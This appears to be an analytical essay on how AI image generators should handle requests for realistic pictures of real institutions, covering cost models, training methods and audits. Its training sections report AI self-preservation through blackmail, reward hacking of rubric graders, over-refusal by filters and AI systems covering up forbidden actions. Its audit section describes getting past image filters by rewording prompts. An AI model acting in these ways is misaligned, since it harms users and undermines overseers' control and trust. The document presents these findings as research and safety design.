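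Generated pictures have nevertheless become more common in aid campaigns, according to researchers and consultants quoted by Down in 2025, partly because they are cheap and nobody has to ask for consent. But some organisations that used realistic ones have since pulled back. In 2023 the Dutch branch of Plan International used generated pictures of girls in a campaign against child marriage, to protect "the privacy and dignity of real girls". By 2025 the charity was advising its staff against using AI to depict individual children. The UN published a video with AI-generated "re-enactments" of wartime sexual violence, in which an invented voice gave a Burundian woman's account of being raped. Down reports that the UN removed it after the Guardian asked about it.

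The newer rules allow for the need to protect people. The UN Department of Peace Operations tells photographers to conceal identities with distance, lighting or silhouette instead of AI. If real pictures would endanger someone, staff may use clearly stylised AI images of sensitive subjects, as long as they leave out identifying details, consult experts and add a lasting disclosure such as "not a documentary depiction". A 2024 code from NetHope, a group of aid organisations, is narrower. As Jumbert quotes it, signatories agree not to publish photorealistic AI images of vulnerable groups where there are high-risk concerns, so the code would not cover an AI picture of a new well.

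There is some evidence that realism also serves charities badly. The University of East Anglia studied 171 generated images from 17 organisations and more than 400 public comments. Nearly 70% of the images were designed to look photographic, and 85% had an appropriate AI caption. Only 80 of the comments were about the humanitarian issue, while 141 were about AI ethics and authenticity and 122 about the quality of the pictures. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), a summary by Bond, the British network of aid organisations, adds that clearly stylised images tend to be better received.

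The published summaries don't compare these comments with comments on ordinary photographs, which may also seldom be about famine. People who comment may also differ from people who donate. The researchers found that donors often rejected generated pictures, even when these spared a survivor from being filmed, because they wanted an authentic witness. Charities may therefore be right to expect complaints, but a donor's wish to see a real face is a poor reason to expose a survivor.

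### Paternalism, satire, fairness and truth

Critics usually call a model paternalistic when it changes or refuses a picture. Their complaint is strongest when the risk is small and the user has explained a sensible purpose. Jang quotes a colleague who compared models to ships, which are safest in the harbour but aren't built to stay there. Strictly, though, paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and a model that declines to fake a council notice is protecting someone other than the user. The word fits better if the model is meant to be protecting viewers, since this assumes that adults can't judge a picture for themselves. But experiments suggest that with today's generators they often can't, and it isn't condescending to take that into account.

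Satire is harder because some of it depends on fooling people. In January 2026 a man sprayed a liquid at the American congresswoman Ilhan Omar during a town hall meeting. An X account then posted a generated picture of her posing with him, as if the two were advertising bottled water, and captioned it "BREAKING: Leaked". According to Lead Stories' *Fake AI-Generated Image Shows Ilhan Omar Posing With Attacker Anthony Kazmierczak* (2026), the account describes itself as making memes to catch gullible people. A cartoon of the two would have made the same accusation without fooling anyone. That would have ruined the account's joke, but only by removing the deception, which harmed Omar. Other deceptive-looking work deserves more protection. Henk van Ess, for example, needed to request realistic images to show what Google's satellite tool would do.

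A rule that is stricter about contested subjects also treats groups unequally. Muslims, migrants and Roma are at the centre of more public arguments than, say, Methodists, so their members would more often receive a painting when they asked for a photo. Ignoring those arguments would not be neutral either, because the same groups would suffer more from false pictures, since more people are ready to believe and share false pictures of them.

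A partial remedy is to ask whether the scene is disputed, rather than whether the group is. A fire crew's visit to a mosque is no more disputed than a visit to a church, so both should get the same response. A scene of a security officer in a face-covering veil is disputed, while one of a librarian in a headscarf mostly isn't.

A picture can harm a group even if it doesn't name the group. *AI Images and Ethics* (2025), by the Dutch aid organisation Mensen met een Missie, points out that pictures of nobody in particular still shape ideas about who suffers and who helps. Image models may also fill in the missing details with clichés. In *The elephant in the room* (2024), Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues asked Midjourney for doctors helping children in Africa, and one result showed an elephant as the doctor. Asking for a named clinic with its real staff and building might well have produced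 a more respectful picture than asking for "a clinic in Africa".

A company mostly doesn't have to decide what is true, a role some critics would also say it has no business taking on. A model can assess whether people would take a picture as a record without knowing whether the event happened, so the answer for the fire brigade is the same even if the crew did visit last spring. But the company does have to judge which scenes are in dispute and how bad a mistake would be, and those judgements are partly political. It can publish them so that people can argue with them, which most companies don't do now.

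### A rule for choosing a response

These considerations can go into a simple sum. For each possible response, estimate

cost = (chance of passing off × harm if it happens) + value lost to the user

and choose the response with the lowest cost. The units are arbitrary, as long as harm and lost value use the same ones. Suppose that a realistic picture has a 2% chance of being passed off, a painted version 0.2%, and no picture none. Suppose also that the user loses nothing if the model complies, 3 units if it restyles the picture and 20 if it refuses.

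| Response | Chance | Value lost | Cost if harm is 500 | Cost if harm is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2% | 0 | 10 | 400 |
| Restyle | 0.2% | 3 | 4 | 43 |
| Refuse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With these numbers, restyling has the lowest expected loss for any harm between about 167 and 8,500. A system that could only comply or refuse would have to start refusing at 1,000, so it would turn away many users who would have been fine with a painting.

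The result depends heavily on how likely the picture is to be passed off as real. The earlier example with two routes to passing off gave about 11 cases in 10,000 pictures, or 0.11%. If that is right for the fire brigade picture and the harm is 500, the expected harm from complying is 0.55, while a painting would be worth 3 less to the volunteer, before counting any remaining risk. The model should then make the snapshot and perhaps suggest a caption. If a painting still cuts the risk to a tenth, it is the better choice only if the harm exceeds about 3,000. Someone who thinks committee slides leak very often will reach a different answer with the same rule.

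The table also assumes that a user who doesn't get the picture gives up. Many could use another hosted tool or an open-weight model. Suppose that 30% of refused users get the realistic picture elsewhere, and that 10% of those offered a painting do so. They lose no value, but their pictures carry the original 2% risk. At a harm of 20,000:

- refusing costs (0.3 × 400) + (0.7 × 20) = 134
- restyling costs (0.1 × 400) + (0.9 × 43) = 79, rounded up

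Restyling now results in a smaller loss than refusing, even when a mistake would be very harmful. Refusing may do even worse than this comparison shows, because the people who go elsewhere are probably not a random sample. If the 30% who leave were the only ones passing illustrations off as real, refusing would prevent none of the deception and would result in a loss of 414, slightly more than complying.

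Some people will reject this part of the calculation because they think a company is responsible for what its own model makes, even if other tools would make the same thing. A printer may likewise decline to print a forged notice that the shop next door would accept. This view is reasonable, and people who hold it can leave substitution out. They should accept, though, that the refusal may then do more to keep the company's conscience clear than to protect the town.

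The sum has two other weaknesses. It counts only harm from pictures passed off as real, so it leaves out Gregory's concern that openly artificial pictures also help people dismiss real ones. It also weighs inconvenience to some people against injury to others, so a loss of 3 units for each of a thousand users outweighs a single harm of 2,000 units, even if that harm falls on a small congregation that gains nothing from the users' pictures. People who find that unacceptable can give extra weight to harm to outsiders.

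### Six requests

Nobody can measure these chances and harms for each request, so a model has to rely on features it can recognise. A specific person, place or event, a recent date and a documentary style mainly raise the chance that people will mistake a picture for a record of something real. A contested subject raises both that chance and the harm, and the harm is smaller if the mistake is easy to correct. In the examples below, each user asks for a realistic picture and gives no further context.

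| Request | Specific referent | Recency | Contested subject | Documentary styling | Ease of correction | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A library's flyer for its own story time | Yes | Upcoming | No | Slight | Easy | Comply |
| The veiled airport agent | An agency | Seems current | Yes | Strong | Moderate | Restyle as a cartoon |
| A named faith group's flood relief | Yes | Last week | Possibly | Strong | Hard | Restyle, or help with real photos |
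| Ancient Pompeii | Yes | Ancient | No | None | Easy | Comply |
| Camp musicians for a memorial page | A named camp | Over 80 years ago | Yes, by deniers | Strong | Hard | Restyle and label |
| Today's queue at a named polling station | Yes | Today | Yes | Strong | Too late to help | Refuse the realistic picture |

The library is advertising its own event, can correct any confusion itself and avoids having to photograph other people's children. The main risk is a detail such as a wheelchair ramp that the building doesn't have. The model can't confirm that the user works there, but a false flyer for a story time would do little damage. Institutions sometimes lose control of pictures in their own name, a problem that doesn't arise when the library's own staff request one. Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026) reports that the National Trust, a British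 heritage charity, paused its TikTok advertising in October 2026 after an automated feature produced AI-generated adverts by mistake.

Supporters of free expression and supporters of restriction will disagree most about the veiled agent. The picture shows no identifiable person and accuses nobody of a crime, so a model could reasonably produce it with a visible mark. A cartoon seems better because it can still make the point about irony, and few people would take it as evidence that the scene took place. The model should give the same response if the user asks for an agent in other religious dress that hides the face.

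Suppose the flood relief request names a Sikh temple and asks for a picture of its volunteers handing out food after last week's flood. Even if they did hand out food, a fake picture could discredit their work once someone exposed it. People are already looking for signs of staging. Driver reports in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* that after heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza in early November 2026, social media users shared a generated picture of a film crew around a flooded tent as proof that the media were faking children's suffering. The model could offer to improve the temple's own photographs or paint the scene for a thank-you card. A strict reader might want the model to refuse if the picture were for a fundraising appeal, since donors could give money because of an event that never took place.

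An illustration of Pompeii before the eruption needs little caution, since nobody will think that a camera recorded it. The main concern is whether it is accurate. The UN Department of Peace Operations suggests the label "Historical re-creation generated using AI, based on archival sources and expert review", but a model shouldn't include "and expert review" unless an expert has reviewed the picture. A snapshot of a newly excavated room would need more caution, because it would look like a record of a current discovery.

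Few living people remember the camp musicians either, but photographs from that period exist and people use them as evidence. Because prisoners did play in camp orchestras, an invented black-and-white photograph could seem plausible to viewers and put false faces, uniforms and instruments into the record. A drawing based on survivors' accounts, with a label inside the picture, would suit a memorial page better. Some memorial staff would reject even that and use only archival material. Others might accept it because, as the lawyers in the Manus and Nauru case reasoned, testimony without pictures reaches fewer people. The model can offer the drawing, help the user look for surviving sketches, and let the memorial decide which to use.

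The polling station example has almost every warning sign. A picture of an enormous queue could persuade people not to vote, and a correction the next morning would come too late for them. Recency matters partly because people want pictures before any exist. In April 2026 American forces rescued two airmen from Iran, and officials released only a short statement in the first hours. Lead Stories' *Image Does NOT Show American F-15 Crew Member After Rescue From Iran* (2026) found that a picture supposedly showing one of them was AI-generated. The rescue was real and the picture was flattering to everyone in it, but it still took the place of a real photograph.

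Honest users lose little if the model refuses to invent an image of today's queue at a polling place, since few of them need one. A drawing of people voting would do for an article about turnout. The refusal will prevent fewer false claims than the company might hope, because anyone can caption an old photograph of a queue with today's date. But a model can show the right building, while an old photograph probably shows the wrong one, which a local voter can notice.

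## Training a model to make these distinctions

The six suggested responses are useful only if a model can extend them to requests that nobody has discussed. A company could try to teach this in five steps:

1. Write guidance that gives reasons and borderline examples.
2. Build pairs of requests that differ in one feature.
3. Collect several responses to each request and grade them.
4. Train the model on good responses, then reward it for producing its own.
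5. Test it on institutions and events that the training left out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have documented most of these steps for other behaviour, such as declining to help with weapons. Using them for harmless-looking pictures and notices is a proposal, and so is building the training data from matched pairs.

### Writing the guidance

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two aids for difficult cases, a list of considerations to balance and short examples near a boundary. Each example usually includes one response that follows the guidance and one that breaks it. For instance, when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the good response supplies the plan and the bad one makes the user deal with ethical questions first.

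An entry on pictures might read:

A realistic picture of a real institution can mislead people who never saw the request. The model should consider how likely that is, how much it would matter, and what the user would lose if it changed the picture. It should tell the user about any change. If a library wants a flyer for its story time, the model should make the flyer without asking for proof that the event is real. If a user wants a photo of a veiled airport agent, the model should draw a cartoon instead and explain why. It should not refuse because the agent is Muslim.

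The first sentence gives the reason for the rest, and some evidence suggests that reasons help. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a behaviour specification with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. The researchers trained models on documents about each version and then on example conversations. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

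Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misconduct. Reasons worked better than subrules against one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, this error fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. In another, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

A model could make a similar error with pictures. If it has learned only to label realistic images, it might treat a label as permission for any image, including a fake one of today's queue at a polling station. Also learning that labels get lost and that a correction would come too late would give it a reason to decline that request.

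Explicit rules are still useful. OpenAI points out that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what will happen to its output, and that specific guidance makes its answers to similar requests more consistent. This applies to almost every picture discussed here.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A good response doesn't show a model which feature of the request made it good. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of a small model. They trained one copy on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political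 positions.

An image model can learn the wrong lesson just as easily. If most of the training requests it is taught to answer with a cartoon contain the word "photo", it may learn to rely on that word. It would then refuse to make a photo of a dragon but produce a realistic image when asked for "a candid shot" of the polling station. If the company takes its examples of disputed events from the news, many will involve Muslims or migrants, and the model may become cautious about those groups instead of about disputed events.

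Models trained to refuse have been sensitive to wording in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

Matched pairs should make such shortcuts less rewarding. In each pair below, only one thing changes.

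| What changes | First request | Second request | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Fire crew visits the local mosque | Fire crew visits the local church | No |
| The word "photo" | A photo of a dragon over a castle | A picture of a dragon over a castle | No |
| Style | Phone snapshot of today's polling queue | Watercolour of today's polling queue | Yes |
| Referent | A named temple's flood relief last week | An invented temple's flood relief last week | Probably |
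| Stated purpose | Fire crew's visit, no purpose given | The same visit, for a slide proposing it | Only the caption |

Pairs with the answer "no" matter as much as the others, because without them the model could learn that every difference calls for a different response. To build a fuller set, the company could vary the five features from the earlier comparison of six requests, making each one present or absent. That gives 2⁵, or 32, versions of a scene, and 80 pairs that differ in exactly one feature. Some versions will be nonsense, such as a recent event in ancient Pompeii, and the writers can drop them.

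### Demonstrating good responses

The company then uses supervised fine-tuning, which means showing the model requests together with good responses until it produces similar ones. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a written policy in the same step. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It put the relevant policy in front of each request, and the model reasoned about the policy before it answered. Another model, also given the policy, filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy text and trained the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learned the policy instead of having to read it each time.

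For the airport agent, the reasoning might be that the agency is real, the subject is disputed, and the scene would look current. The answer would be a cartoon with a one-sentence explanation.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, resisted more attempts to get around its rules than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. Since o1 was also better at reasoning in general, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this training.

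A test outside OpenAI found that unsafe behavior can persist after a model is trained to reason about safety. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning from larger open models. The small models learned to reason about policies but still gave some unsafe answers, which tended to resemble what they would have produced before the training. Many of these failures were inconsistent, and when the researchers sampled eight answers to a request that a model had answered unsafely, more than half were often safe. Choosing the answer least like those of the model before training reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

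These models were much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the requests were openly harmful. If the finding carries over, a user who gets a cartoon of the airport agent may only have to press "try again" to get the photo.

### Rewarding safer forms of help

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Safe-completion training*, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, changes what earns a high score. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The newer method, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, first demonstrates three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safer partial answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then gives each response the reward

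reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious violation scores 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. An unexplained refusal is safe but earns very little, because it helps nobody. A response can also earn credit for helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something else that suits the user's goal.

In the airport agent's case, to use invented scores, a convincing snapshot might get 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. A cartoon with an explanation might get 0.8 and 1, for a higher reward of 0.8. For the library's flyer, a realistic picture might get 1 and 0.98, and the model would learn to keep it realistic.

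OpenAI compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and the other used o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many ways. OpenAI also had people judge answers to 2,000 of the requests, all about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy.

| People's judgements | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
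|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: safe answers | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: more helpful answer | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: safe answers | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: more helpful answer | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. On requests related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched pair, however, automated grading found a few more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit acts after safe-completion training.

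Those results are encouraging for a model that should often change a picture instead of refusing to make it. But the requests were for text, and most concerned wrongdoing, where the danger is in the answer itself, such as the quantities for an explosive. A grader can find those by reading the answer, but its safety score for a picture would have to include a guess about who will forward it.

### Grading with a rubric

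A single score for "safety" leaves the grader to decide what counts as safe. A rubric divides that judgement into separate criteria, which a language model can check one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics written for individual medical and science questions as the reward in training. Models trained with their best version scored up to 31% higher on a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on a science benchmark, than models trained with a grader that gave each answer an overall rating. These are relative gains, and medicine and science have better-established right answers than the question of how to handle a picture.

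*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward. Each criterion has a weight *w*, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The grader sets *g* to 1 if the criterion is true of the response and to 0 if it isn't. Then

reward = (Σ *w* × *g* over desirable criteria + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over undesirable criteria) / Σ |*w*| over all criteria

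Here is an invented rubric for the airport agent.

| Criterion | Weight | Snapshot | Cartoon with explanation | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the scene the user wanted | +3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells the user how a realistic version could mislead | +2 | No | Yes | No |
| Could pass for a photo of a real event | −4 | Yes | No | No |
| Implies that the agent's religion is the problem | −1 | No | No | No |
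| **Reward** | | **0.4** | **1.0** | **0.5** |

The cartoon scores highest, as intended, but the bare refusal scores higher than the snapshot because an empty response meets none of the undesirable criteria. If the model seldom produces the cartoon during training, it may learn to refuse instead. Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score avoids this, since the refusal would then score close to zero.

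Rubrics can also reward padding. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. After training, the rubric grader preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The new model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. According to the survey, a model could satisfy some of the safety criteria by adding a stock disclaimer.

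The model could game a criterion such as "states that the picture is not a photograph" in the same way, by attaching that sentence to every picture it makes, even a picture of a dragon. Users would soon stop reading it. The rubric needs a criterion that deducts points for unnecessary warnings.

### What the costs imply

Any reward sets a price on each kind of mistake, even if nobody chose the prices deliberately. Suppose a false block costs 1, a harmful compliance costs 9, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of misuse is *p*, counting misuse by anyone who later shares the picture, then complying costs 9*p* on average and restricting costs 1 − *p*. Restricting is cheaper when

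9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/10

If complying with a harmful request does nine times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, the model should restrict a request only if the chance of misuse exceeds 10%. In general, the threshold is *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the harm from blocking a legitimate request and *H* is the harm from complying with a harmful one.

The earlier guess for pictures like the fire brigade's was about 0.11%, far below 10%. At that rate, restricting them is right only if complying with a harmful request is about 900 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A fake picture of a queue on election day might be that bad, but one of a friendly visit to a mosque almost certainly isn't. The weight given to harm therefore has to vary with the request, and a single threshold for all realistic pictures would be wrong.

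If a model can restyle a picture instead of refusing, it can intervene at a much lower chance of misuse and should refuse much less often. Suppose that restyling burdens an innocent user 15% as much as a refusal would, as in the earlier example, and cuts the expected harm from misuse to a tenth. The model should then comply if the chance of misuse is below about 1.8%, restyle if it is between 1.8% and 49%, and refuse only above that.

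The thresholds will be far off if graders see only one kind of error. Suppose a company pays testers to find convincing fakes and trains the model on what they report. False blocks then carry no penalty, so the threshold falls to zero and the model does best by restricting everything. If graders notice one false block in ten, the effective penalty is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1.1% instead of 10%. Relying on users' ratings causes the opposite problem. Users complain when a picture is refused, but they seldom report that a colleague later posted a picture as real, so the model learns to comply with everything.

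Both errors are hard to see at the time of grading. A polite message and a pleasant watercolour seem helpful unless the grader knows that the user needed a photo, and the harm from a realistic snapshot may come weeks later. A company could tell graders the user's true purpose for some requests and, for others, give them an invented but plausible account of what later happened to the picture, so that they consider both errors. If most of the invented accounts end in scandal, however, the model will become too cautious.

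### Training the assistant or the image generator

All the methods above suit the assistant that writes the image generator's instructions, because it has the user's stated purpose, can ask a question, and can tell the user that it has changed something. The closest documented use of these methods for pictures is safe-completion training, which OpenAI credits for the lower rate of forbidden images in Images 2.0's thinking mode.

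A generator typically receives only the final instructions and perhaps some uploaded images. A company could train it to avoid realistic fire engines with real badges, or to print a label on anything that looks like a news photo. The generator would then apply these rules to everyone, including a film student whose purpose was clear from the conversation with the assistant. It also can't explain why it left out a badge, so the user might take the omission for an error.

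Training the generator makes the most sense when there is no assistant, as with an open-weight model or a program that sends instructions directly to the generator.

Even if a company trains only the assistant, it should grade the finished pictures. The assistant might ask for a watercolour and get something close to a photograph, and a grader who read only the instructions would reward the assistant anyway. Drawing a picture for every trial response is expensive, so the company might grade only the instructions for most responses and the pictures for a sample.

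### Whether the lesson carries over

No training set will include every institution, so the method depends on the model applying what it has learned to institutions it wasn't trained on. The best evidence that this can work comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied an older Claude model that sometimes acted unethically in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

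In these examples, the response that the user would see included the reasoning. That is convenient for pictures, because a good response already includes a sentence telling the user why the model made a cartoon. That sentence could also help teach the model the reason.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a less direct kind of training, writing conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These reduced bad behaviour as much as the largest set of direct examples did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

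A company could try the same approach here. It could train a model to advise a charity's press officer on whether to use a generated picture in an appeal, then check whether the model becomes more careful with the pictures it makes itself.

A company shouldn't assume, without testing, that well-explained guidance will carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved, including by hacking real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, now wants its research to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. That goal suggests that Anthropic can't yet predict this reliably. These remarks are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some training carried over and some didn't.

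Neither publication tested whether a model can recognise pictures that people might pass off as real. That is probably also harder than learning not to blackmail. Blackmail is plainly wrong, and the model mainly had to learn not to do it under pressure. With a picture of a bike lane, the model has to estimate how likely people are to take it as real and how much that would matter, and a good reason doesn't provide those estimates.

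The final test therefore has to differ substantially from the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. A model trained on fire brigades in forty towns will probably handle the forty-first, so testing it on that one would reveal little. The company should leave whole kinds of institution, such as hospitals and ferry operators, and whole kinds of event, such as closures and award ceremonies, out of training and test on them. It could also train mostly on pictures and test on written notices, or train in English and test in Polish.

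The company should also test the group pairs on groups left out of training. If the training covers mosques, churches and temples, the company could hold back synagogues and Roma community centres. A model that treats the familiar groups equally but is more cautious with the new ones has memorised which groups to treat equally without learning the general rule, and the company would need to revise its training pairs.

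## Auditing the behaviour

A company can test whether its model has learned the general lesson by trying it on hospitals and ferry operators that the training left out. It learns less about what the public gets, because the finished product also has filters, an app and a developer interface. The company is also assessing its own model. Most outside evidence on image generators comes from journalists and campaigners, who typically ask for something false and count how often they get it.

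### Tests that request false pictures

In October 2025 two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2. They used the 20 most recent claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named officials (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Sora 2 made videos for 11 of the claims at the first attempt and for five more after the analysts reworded their prompts, for instance by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official".

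Google's Nano Banana Pro was even more compliant. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports a test of 30 claims, five on each of six subjects, in which the model produced a picture for every claim at the first attempt. In three cases it added convincing details that nobody had requested. For example, the prompt for an MSNBC news broadcast named no presenter, but the picture showed a real one, Nicolle Wallace. An auditor therefore has to inspect the picture as well as the prompt.

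Brewster and Rubinson (2024) used much the same method for NewsGuard in *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, giving three generators the same 20 prompts.

| Test | Generator | Requests | False pictures or videos produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and Rubinson, August 2024 | Grok | 20 | 16 |
| Same test | Midjourney | 20 | 9 |
| Same test | DALL·E 3 | 20 | 2 |
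| Rubinson and Chomnalez, October 2025 | Sora 2 | 20 | 16 (11 at the first attempt) |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson, December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 | 30 |

The three results from 2024 can be compared with each other, but the full table is a poor measure of progress because the claims changed and only Sora 2's testers reworded refused prompts. The samples are also small. If the 20 claims for Sora 2 had been a random sample, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

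The newest results are no better. On 28 October 2026, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images relaying false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections 80% of the time. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran tests from the spring on six generators for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, they reported real safety improvements at only one company.

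Text models may do better. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. But answering a question about a false story is a different task from illustrating one, so a company shouldn't use good results on such questions as evidence of how a model handles illustrations.

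NewsGuard's image tests have the same weakness as OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, because a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score. DALL·E 3's good result in 2024 partly reflects a rule against naming public figures. It refused to show Donald Trump speaking to cheering Black supporters, but the same rule would also have blocked an honest illustration of a real rally.

People mostly discover false blocks by accident. The Markup's *How We Tested AI-Generated Dance Videos* (2026) describes a test in which journalists asked several generators for dances such as the Macarena. They had to edit three of their prompts for Sora 2 because some words triggered OpenAI's filter.

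### Measuring both kinds of error

Anthropic uses the same test to check whether its text models decline harmful election requests and help with legitimate ones. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

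This test is much better designed, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But Anthropic combines wrongful refusals and harmful answers in one figure. If each prompt ran once, Sonnet 4.6 made a single mistake, and readers can't tell which kind it was. That hardly matters for one mistake, but a model that scored 90% might have written 60 pieces of misinformation or turned away 60 honest campaigners.

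Near-perfect scores like these also suggest that the two kinds of request were easy to tell apart. The same models did worse in simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time in those conversations, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

An image audit needs legitimate requests that closely resemble harmful ones, like the questions Zheng, Morgan and colleagues collected for text. These could include a security-camera still for a student film, a fake news photo for a lesson on spotting fakes, a picture of a polling station for a voting guide, and the fire crew at the mosque. OpenAI's tests of its 2025 generator show that a company can measure false blocks.

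### Choosing the requests

An audit might start with 50 scenes: 20 ordinary ones, such as a library's story time; 20 borderline ones, such as a temple's flood relief; and 10 where a realistic picture would do serious damage, such as today's queue at a polling station. Before anyone runs a prompt, a panel should write down which responses it would accept for each scene. For the veiled airport agent, it might accept either a cartoon or a clearly marked snapshot, since reasonable people disagree about that case.

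The auditors then write versions of each scene that differ in one feature at a time:

- The institution is real or invented.
- The style is a phone snapshot or a watercolour.
- The user gives no purpose, an honest purpose, or a plainly deceptive one.

That makes 12 versions of each scene, or 600 requests. NewsGuard also varied the purpose when it tested text models. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, NewsGuard asked about each of 19 false narratives neutrally, in a way that assumed the story was true, and as someone who openly wanted disinformation.

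The choice of institutions can change an audit's result. In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts that carried eight false claims. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT imitated the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV itself, but not the New York Times or the BBC. An auditor who tested only the last two would have found no imitations by ChatGPT. Sommerhalder (2026), in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT*, found similar gaps with Swiss outlets, again mainly in ChatGPT. The sample should therefore include small institutions and several countries and languages.

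Each request should run several times, because the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a picture the next time. But five answers to one prompt tell an auditor less than one answer to each of five prompts. If *n* is the number of outputs, *m* the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between repeats of the same request, then

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Fifty scenes with five repeats give 250 outputs for each version. If the correlation between repeats of the same scene (ρ) is 0.6, these give about as much information as 74 independent outputs. Auditors with money left over should usually spend it on more scenes rather than more repeats.

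### Edits, dates and interfaces

Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole sequences of edits, because users can fix a picture's flaws one message at a time. An auditor could start with a watercolour of the mosque visit and ask the model to make it look more like a photo, then remove the caption, then add this morning's date in the corner. A second run would request all these changes in one message. If the model declines the single message but completes the sequence, it has judged each edit separately without considering the final picture. The audit also needs innocent sequences, such as an illustrator repeatedly adjusting the light, so that a model can't pass by treating all repeated edits as suspicious.

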